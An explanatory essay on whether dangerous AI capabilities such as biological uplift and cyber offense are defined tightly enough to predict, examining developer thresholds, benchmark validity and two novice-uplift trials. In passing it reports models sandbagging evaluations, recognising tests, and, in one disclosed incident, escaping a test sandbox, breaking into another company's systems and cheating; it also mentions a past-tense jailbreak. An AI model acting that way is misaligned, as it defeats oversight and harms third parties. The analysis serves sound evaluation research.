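# Are dangerous AI capabilities defined narrowly enough to predict?

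## What does it mean to predict a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone, or the model itself, cause serious harm. AI companies run these tests, mostly before release, on the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Outside groups run some of the tests too. Testers might ask the model virology exam questions, have it try to break into a practice computer system, or see how far volunteers get with its help.

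*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, separates whether a model is capable of extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to use its capabilities that way. The paper defines extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious social and political disruption. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developers never intended. In a capability evaluation, testers therefore assume bad intent and look only at what the model could contribute.

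*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous, and the same skill can matter far more with some users than with others.

Three of these capabilities recur in company policies and forecasts. *Biological uplift* is how much better people do at biology tasks relevant to making a weapon with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. "Uplift" by itself means the same comparison for any task. It measures how people perform with the model, so a model's high score on a written exam does not by itself show uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes harmful uplift as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm,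 which safety evaluations rarely measure.

*Autonomous replication* is a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. Shevlane and colleagues called their version "self-proliferation" and included several abilities in it, such as escaping the local computer system, earning money, and using the money to rent computing power.

*Cyber offense* means finding weaknesses in computer systems, turning them into working attacks, or running an intrusion from start to finish. Shevlane and colleagues define the category as a list of things a model can do, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as a set of risks, namely large-scale, sophisticated attacks that AI makes possible by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or raising the impact of their operations. A model could have every skill on the list without those attacks happening.

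### Who relies on the predictions

Developers have to decide what protections a model needs before they fully know what it can do. Several of them use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

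This requires the company to look ahead. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which the solver gets past a practice system's defences to find hidden information. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and planned as though each new model could reach the High level.

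Within a year, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the next threshold, Critical. Critical means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Less than four weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies as its first model to reach Critical.

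Governments rely on the same tests. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's (2026) post on the third version of its own threshold policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, notes that companies and governments partly base highly consequential release decisions on such evaluations. External evaluators run some of them, often with limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

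Some forecasters publish probabilities for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one survey of such forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked in *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a model scored High or above on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before safeguards. The listed forecast was 10%. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI began treating two systems as High in biology and chemistry that year, but as a "precautionary approach", because it lacked "definitive evidence". Even for a question this specific, someone has to decide whether treating a model as High counts as reporting that it scored High. And a forecaster who got it right would have predicted a company's announcement, which can differ from what the model could do.

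### Score, ability, use and harm

All these people would describe themselves as predicting dangerous capabilities, yet they are often predicting different things. "The next model will be dangerous at cyber offense" can refer to any of the following:

- a **score**, the result the model will get on a named test;
- an **ability**, what the model can do more generally, of which the test is only a sample;
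- a **use**, what people, or AI agents acting on their own, go on to do with that ability;
- a **harm**, the damage that follows in the world.

Terms from testing theory help keep these apart. An ability such as "cyber offense" is a *construct*, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from measurements. The *prediction target* is the exact quantity or event that a prediction will be scored against, and it can sit at any of the four levels. The *criterion* is the real-world outcome that a test is meant to predict, which for these tests is usually a use or a harm. There are also two kinds of prediction here. A forecaster uses today's models to predict next year's, while a developer with fresh test results uses them to predict real-world outcomes.

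A forecaster writes that Larch, an invented model still in training, will be "a serious cyber-offense risk". When a colleague asks what that means, the forecaster makes four predictions. Larch will solve at least 70% of a published set of capture-the-flag exercises. It will be able to break into an ordinary mid-sized company's network with no human help. Criminal groups will be using it in intrusions within six months of its release. Because of Larch, losses to ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) will rise by at least a fifth in the year after its release.

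In April the developer runs the exercises and Larch solves 74%. The forecaster was right about the score.

Next, testers build a replica of a company network and run Larch on it twenty times. The earlier exercises were separate puzzles, each with a known solution, while the replica requires one long sequence of steps with many possible dead ends. Larch completes it once. On most interpretations, the forecaster was wrong about the ability, though anyone who cares only whether Larch can do it at all will cite the one success.

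Criminal groups start using Larch anyway. Their own people choose the victims and step in whenever the model stalls, so its weakness at long sequences hardly hinders them. The forecaster correctly predicted this use, but no test of Larch working alone would have revealed the reason for it.

A year after Larch's release, ransomware losses have barely changed. Software companies have used Larch to find and fix flaws in their own code, and more firms have kept good backups. The forecaster seems to have been wrong about the harm, but losses might have fallen steeply without Larch, and there is no way to check.

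If the April testers had used careless prompts and given Larch no tools, it might have scored 40%, and a developer reassured by that score would have underestimated Larch's ability. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If the forecaster had predicted only "a serious cyber-offense risk", both the forecaster and any critic could have claimed to be right.

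Larch is made up, but similar breaks between levels occur in real cases. Anthropic encountered the one between score and ability when it found its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of its quick, easy biology tests, so it can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

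As evidence of use, Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The model was put to serious use even though it could not be relied on to do the whole job. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure about harm. Several kinds of attack have increased, but better detection or other causes could account for some of the rise, and they consider it uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or severe overall.

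The levels also don't always occur in order. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The damage happened during the test, and no malicious user was involved. The break-in was better evidence of what the models could do than any score they got by cheating.

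### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues write that a system's performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap" and attribute it to several causes that operate at different levels.

Part of the problem is that tests can mismeasure a model's ability. Scores can be too high because a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, or because its training data may include the test questions, so that the score partly reflects memory. Models in experiments have also scored below their ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In some of those experiments, the models were told in the prompt that high scores would lead to restrictions on deployment. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour during a test harder to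 interpret.

Even a sound measurement may not carry over to real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Both findings come from ordinary uses of models that are now old, so applying them to weapons work or break-ins requires an inference. Still, the programming result bears directly on uplift, because even the people using the AI misjudged whether it helped them.

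Testers also can't foresee everything users will try. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on the context, the prompt and connected tools.

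The gap between test results and real-world capability doesn't seem to always run in the same direction, so adding a safety margin may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-deployment tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness, but also that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They call it unclear whether the results of biological and chemical evaluations under- or overestimate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. These positions are compatible if they concern different quantities. A test can overstate how useful a model is as an everyday assistant and still miss what a determined person with better tools, more time and many attempts could get out of it. Prediction would then be harder, because the same score would be too high for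 one target and too low for the other.

Stronger models won't close this gap by themselves, because it concerns what a measurement represents, however much ability it records. Better tests might close it, provided they have something definite to measure. It is an open question whether "biological uplift", "autonomous replication" and "cyber offense" each name one thing, defined precisely enough that people who disagree could agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. Even if they do, it is unclear how much we could learn about harm from a correct prediction about that thing.

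## When is a target defined well enough to predict?

Decision analysts use the *clairvoyant test* to catch vague questions. Ronald Howard, who helped found their field, imagined a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future but won't interpret anything. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it at once. If the clairvoyant would first have to ask what it means, the question isn't ready to forecast, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whose forecast was right.

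For the invented model Larch, the prediction "Larch will solve at least 70% of these capture-the-flag exercises" very nearly passes. The clairvoyant might ask how many attempts Larch gets at each exercise and whose tools it uses, but a sentence or two would settle both points. The prediction "Larch will be able to break into an ordinary mid-sized company's network" fails. Larch got through the replica network once in twenty runs, and the clairvoyant, who knew this in advance, still can't say whether it counts as "able to".

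The test establishes only that an answer can be right or wrong, not that the question is worth asking. A question about the number of commas in Larch's release notes would easily pass.

A broad question can pass the clairvoyant test if someone states what its parts are and how they add up. Consumer price inflation covers thousands of goods and services, but statistical offices publish what goes into the basket and how they weight it, so economists can forecast inflation to a decimal place and check their forecasts a few weeks later. "Larch will give a beginner meaningful help with one routine laboratory step" is much narrower, but the clairvoyant couldn't judge it without knowing what counts as "meaningful". Narrowing a target often makes it clearer because there is less to define, but a well-specified broad target can be just as clear. Whether broad or narrow targets are easier to predict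 is a separate question.

Unlike inflation, uplift compares two situations, with the model and without it, and only one of them happens. The clairvoyant can see only that one, so can't observe the difference. In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers by lot to work with or without the model, so the clairvoyant can see both results and compare them. But the question is then about those volunteers in that trial, who may not be much like the people anyone is worried about.

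### The 108 meanings of "biological uplift"

Suppose a forecaster writes that the next model "will provide biological uplift". The clairvoyant would need to know at least six more things: who gets the help, what the comparison is, what the task is, which outcome counts, how much time people have, and what kind of access they have to the model (the public version with its refusals and filters, say, or one without them). Here are some reasonable answers to the first four:

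- **Actor:** a beginner, a trained biologist, or a funded team.
- **Comparison:** the internet alone, last year's models, or an expert on call.
- **Task:** planning, acquiring materials, production, or the whole project from start to finish.
- **Outcome:** how many people succeed, how good their work is, or how quickly they finish.

That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 different targets. Adding two time limits and two kinds of access would bring the total to 432.

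The answers can easily conflict. A model might help beginners a great deal with planning but do nothing for trained biologists, who already know how to plan. It might be a large improvement over the internet but no improvement over last year's model. Two forecasters could then disagree about whether the model provides uplift, and each could support their view with a sound study.

This wouldn't matter much if all 108 answers rose and fell together. People rarely argue about what "tall" means, because nearly every way of measuring height puts people in the same order. If the model that most helps beginners to plan is also the one that most helps funded teams with production, then "biological uplift" is a fair name for what the answers have in common, and a forecaster loses little by leaving out the details. But if the answers rank models differently, using one name for all of them obscures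 those differences.

### What the companies' thresholds specify

Developers' capability thresholds are the most consequential targets, because safeguards depend on whether a model has reached one. The table checks three developers' current biology thresholds against the six things the clairvoyant would ask. The wording comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models.

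| | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | OpenAI: High | Google: uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| **Comparison** | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
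| **Task** | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment | Creating a known threat | "Reference scenarios", not defined |
| **Outcome** | The model can "significantly help" | The model replaces a world-leading specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the task | Additional expected harm at "severe" scale, not defined |
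| **Time allowed** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Model access** | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the threshold, but tests use a version that almost never refuses | Without safeguards |

None of the four includes a time limit. This is a serious omission, because help that lets a beginner finish in a month may be useless to one who has only a weekend, and a beginner with enough time might finish without help.

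Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is by far the most definite, mostly because of its footnotes. One describes the team, another gives 2023 as the comparison year, and a third sets the scale of harm as at least as great as that of COVID-19. The threshold for known weapons has no such footnotes. Its key phrase is "significantly help", and even someone who knew exactly how many people would succeed with and without the model would still need to know how large a difference counts as significant.

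Each policy uses a loosely defined word, though at a different point. OpenAI puts numbers on "severe harm" (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but none on "meaningful". Anthropic explicitly uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning. Google's glossary doesn't define "severe". This has been a bigger problem since April 2026, when Google added a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe", because the two thresholds have different consequences and the line between them is undefined. Google DeepMind (2025) had described an earlier revision as sharpening its definitions, but the aim was to identify the threats that most need strict governance rather than to make them measurable.

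A deeper problem with Google's wording is that it depends on a quantity no future record will contain, the additional expected harm compared with a world in which generative AI doesn't exist. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by likelihood, and the clairvoyant sees only what does happen. Additional expected harm may well be the right quantity for a company to consider when it decides whether to release something, but the most a forecaster can predict is whether Google will announce that a model has reached the level.

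The cyber thresholds are, if anything, looser. Google's requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" and doesn't specify an actor. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had only ever had cyber operations under assessment, and that its February 2026 rewrite dropped its references to them without giving a reason. OpenAI's High level is for models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this "pretty vague" and adds that a threshold about automation could miss AI that gives human attackers an enormous boost, which might happen well before AI automates anything.

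Small differences in wording can change whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical level. The framework requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level, after earlier saying only that it could not rule this out. The announcement describes a model that can find and exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help at two steps out of fifty would meet the second description but not the first. OpenAI was probably just paraphrasing for a general audience, but anyone who had bet on when a model would reach Critical would want to know which wording counted.

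OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still sorts its evaluations into High and Critical. None of the three companies currently has a threshold for autonomous replication, though OpenAI lists it among the capabilities it is still researching.

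Other developers do no better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The reviewers took their criteria from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their rules, so 34% is not a failing grade. But every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The reviewers concluded that such vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do. Anthropic and Google have both revised their policies since, but the table shows that some of those words remain.

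### Why developers keep the wording general

Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in any detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It gave up prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. OpenAI chooses some test scores beforehand but treats them as indications. A group of its leaders then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how well the tests worked. Google writes that the science is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

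These are good reasons not to fix the test in advance, but weaker reasons not to fix the target. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons specifies a kind of team and a comparison year without tying the company to any test. It's hard to see why the threshold for known weapons couldn't do the same, or why Google couldn't say roughly how many deaths are "severe". Anthropic acknowledges that flexible standards create a problem, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it hopes to become more specific over time.

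The better argument for loose targets is that nobody can foresee every case. Anthropic has probably worked hardest on its threshold for automated research, which is meant to catch the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. In the February 2026 version, according to Williams and Freund, a model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic revised how it would apply the threshold in April and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question behind the July revision was whether the threshold has been crossed if AI tools are speeding up research enormously but other things are slowing it down, so that overall progress is flat. Anthropic decided that it hasn't. The clairvoyant would ask this sort of question, but nobody thought of it until after months of discussion.

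So revising a definition can be a sign that people are taking it seriously, but it still causes problems for forecasters. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, so anyone who had predicted in March when a model would reach it had made a prediction about the old wording.

Loose wording also makes it easier for a company's incentives to affect whether it declares a threshold reached. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for the February rewrite was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The less definite the threshold, the easier it is to give in to that incentive without anyone, including the people making the decision, being able to tell when it happened.

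Anthropic has admitted that its preset levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It explains that in some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it, because the science of evaluation isn't good enough to give a decisive answer. The clairvoyant could resolve this factual uncertainty immediately, and better trials would reduce it, but neither would settle how much help counts as helping "significantly". Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its own doubts made for a weak case.

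### Validity

A target can be well defined and still be the wrong one. "Scores above 80% on this virology exam" passes the clairvoyant test, but people want to know whether the model could help someone cause an outbreak. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure things like anxiety, which had no single observable outcome to check a questionnaire against.

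Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard answer in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They proposed starting with a theory of what the construct should and shouldn't be related to, then checking whether the test scores fit that pattern. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that this evidence supports reading its scores as measurements of the construct. No single result proves construct validity, and a bad result can mean that either the test or the theory is poor.

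Evidence that tests measure "cyber offense" would take three forms. Capture-the-flag exercises and replica networks should rank models in much the same order, which is *convergent* validity. Scores on one cyber test should agree more closely with scores on another cyber test than with scores on a chemistry exam, which is *discriminant* validity. Models with higher scores should also help real attackers get into more networks, or do more damage once inside. This is *criterion* validity, which most people assume a test has when they read its results.

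Discriminant validity is easy to overlook because a test can lack it and still produce good-looking results. Suppose better models are better at everything. Scores on two cyber tests would then correlate strongly, but so would scores on a cyber test and a chemistry exam. Any measure of general ability would predict the cyber score, but the forecast would contain nothing specific to cyber offense. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in many safety benchmarks, whose scores correlate strongly with general capability.

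### Reliability

*Reliability* is how consistent the results are when testers run the same model again or give the same answers to a different grader. Vague definitions tend to make results less reliable. If graders don't know what "meaningful help" means, each will interpret it differently, and their disagreement will add noise to the scores.

Even experts can find it hard to agree. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, mostly on subjects such as mental health and bias. One said that clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm in their field, and that getting usable ratings from them took group training sessions and several rounds of marking. Another called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". For example, a virology exam could give the same score every time,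 and we could still learn almost nothing from it about whether anyone could do the work.

Some of the interviewees didn't want to eliminate the disagreement. They thought that low agreement among raters reflects real differences in what people consider safe. If they are right, training every grader to apply one definition makes the scores more consistent but not more correct. The same could be true of "meaningful" help with a weapon, although in that case, unlike with stereotypes or offensive speech, one can at least imagine checking whether the help worked.

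Unreliable measurements also weaken every relationship that a researcher might hope to find. The formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences rather than random error. The errors in the test are unrelated to the errors in the criterion, so they spread out each set of measurements without making the two vary together. This lowers the correlation, which is the variation the two share divided by how spread out each one is.

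Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's true cyber ability correlates at 0.8 with the true damage attackers do with it, which would be an excellent result. Suppose also that the test of ability has a reliability of 0.7, and that the measure of damage has a reliability of 0.5 because victims keep quiet and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The measured correlation would then be about 0.47, which is 0.8 times the square root of 0.7 × 0.5. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, so ability would appear to account for 22% of the differences in damage when it really accounts for 64%.

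A perfect test would raise the observed correlation only to about 0.57, while perfect records of damage, with the original test, would raise it to 0.67. In this example, someone who wanted to show that the test predicts harm would do better to spend money on recording incidents than on improving the test. Most of the effort in AI evaluation does not go into recording incidents.

The formula assumes that errors in the test are independent of errors in the outcome. If the same AI judge graded both, its biases would raise the correlation. Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. Random error that hardly matters between a weak model and a strong one can hide the differences between models of similar ability, which are the ones forecasters are usually asked about.

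### What happens when researchers check

AI benchmarks have mostly not met these standards. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) audited 445 benchmarks of AI capabilities. According to the summary in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), nearly all had weaknesses in how they defined the concept, how they turned it into a test, or how well the scores supported the claims people made from them.

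Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ran their own test on five popular safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has a set of harmful requests and a scorer, which is an AI judge with instructions for deciding whether a model's response is unsafe. All five take their categories of harm from the major AI companies' usage policies. For each of 13 openly available models, the researchers scored the responses to every set of requests with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations. They generated each response only once and gave it to all five scorers, so any difference between the scores had to come from the scorers.

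The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses to its requests as unsafe. The other four scorers rated the same responses about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which has the strictest standard of evidence of the five, requires specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer seems to count almost anything that looks like an answer. Neither is malfunctioning, but they define "unsafe" differently, so a percentage that looks like a fact about the model also depends on the scorer's definition.

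Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The typical spread was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for requests, though the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. Rankings were steady at the top and bottom but varied in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places depending on the combination of scorer and requests.

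They also checked convergent and discriminant validity, using a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If "fraud" means the same thing in different benchmarks, two benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on another category, such as malware. Only four of the ten categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01. Fraud did best, with a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks, against 0.81 between fraud and the other categories within a benchmark. Malware, the category closest to cyber offense, narrowly failed, at 0.78 against 0.81. Privacy failed badly, at 0.29 against 0.69, so a model's privacy rank depended more on who wrote the benchmark than on any shared concept of privacy.

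The results for narrow targets are more ambiguous than a pass or fail suggests. Malware scores from different benchmarks agreed quite well, but no better than scores for different kinds of harm within a single benchmark. This may be because a model that goes along with one harmful request tends to go along with others. A malware score would then be a decent measure of that general tendency but would reveal little that is specific to malware.

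It is uncertain how far this carries over to dangerous capabilities. The five benchmarks measure whether a model will comply with a harmful request, which is closer to propensity than to capability, and the study covered only a few open models. The scoring problem should be smaller for capture-the-flag exercises, because the model either finds the hidden information or doesn't. Written biology answers that an AI judge marks against a rubric look much more like the study's benchmarks, so forecasting their scores partly means forecasting how the judge will mark them.

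Evidence on criterion validity is even scarcer. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue from 28 cases in fields such as medicine, education and software that developers rarely check benchmarks against results in practice. They were collecting failures, so their cases can't show how common failure is. In one case, a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. Researchers could discover this because hospitals record who develops sepsis and there are many cases. Nobody has comparable records for biological weapons. Attackers break into computer networks every day, so for cyber offense researchers could in principle check benchmarks against real attacks, if investigators could find out which attackers had used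 which model.

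## Do different measures of biological uplift agree?

A forecaster could leave "biological uplift" undefined if all 108 versions of it rose and fell together. Two studies published in February 2026 give early evidence on whether they do. Both compared novices using AI models from around mid-2025 with novices using only the internet, and they differed mainly in the kind of work. In one study, novices did several times better with models on *in silico* tasks, which people do entirely on a computer or in writing. In the other, novices with models were no more likely to finish *wet-lab* tasks, which people do by hand in a laboratory.

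### Two trials with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, helped 57 people with biology tasks. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, with access to models assigned at random. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

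The researchers estimate that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, and that their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology problem, they scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key published paper, which left less for a model to contribute. If so, some of the gain on the other tasks may have come from models helping novices find the right information.

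Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only the internet. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per virology question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes on the same questions. The written results depend on ten people, usually two per question, and everyone knew whether they were using a model. Models alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 0.49 against 0.25 on one set of molecular biology questions.

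*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the wet-lab trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, where they were given goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant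 was in.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

This trial was much closer to real laboratory work than a written exam, but it left out a lot. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants couldn't study the subject between sessions, post questions online or email anyone who might know the answer, all of which a determined person would do.

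The two results are compatible. A novice with 17% accuracy still gets about five answers in six wrong. Suppose that a project requires three equally hard answers in a row, and that one mistake ruins it. A novice's chance of getting all three right would rise from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, yet a trial with 77 people in each group would most likely have no successes in either. Real tasks are less tidy, but the example shows how a large gain on single questions can fail to show up in a trial that measures whether people complete a whole task.

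### One trial, several verdicts

The Active Site trial alone also supports different verdicts, depending on which outcome is measured. The table shows results for the core workflow and the four main tasks, plus a second cell culture result for only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

| Outcome | Internet alone | With models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
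| **Cell culture, everyone** | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| **Cell culture, regular attenders** | 62.5% | 79.7% | +17.2 | 1.28 |
| **Cloning** | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
| **Virus production** | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| **Measurement** | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 |

The top row is the best candidate for the main result, because the researchers committed to it before they saw any data. But it depends on nine people. The 95% interval for its ratio (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

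The improvement in cell culture just missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. Neither result is strong evidence, because the researchers tested only for improvement and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Participants with access to models did succeed about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, a step they added after seeing the results. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core workflow and a prediction of 1.42 for a "typical" task of the same kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that AI models help at least a little with such a task.

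The most favourable measure is partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. The model group fell behind only on the last step of cloning, which is the step that counts as success. The steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who finishes the fifth step of a task has also finished the fourth. If more people with models started a task, that alone could keep the group ahead for most of its steps.

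A forecaster who had written "models will help novices in the laboratory" could cite most of these figures, and a critic could cite the main outcome. The trial was too small to settle the argument. Far fewer people completed the workflow than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. These predictions were too high for both groups of participants, especially the group with models.

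### Ratios, differences and a score of 125%

Whether the trial proved the surveyed forecasters wrong about uplift depends on how uplift is measured. They expected an increase from 12% to 27%, which is a gain of 15 percentage points, or a 2.25-fold increase. The trial's interval for the difference ends at about 7 points, well below their forecast, but its interval for the ratio includes 2.25.

The table has the same ambiguity. Models helped most with measurement if we compare ratios (eight people succeeded instead of five), but most with cell culture if we compare differences (53 instead of 42).

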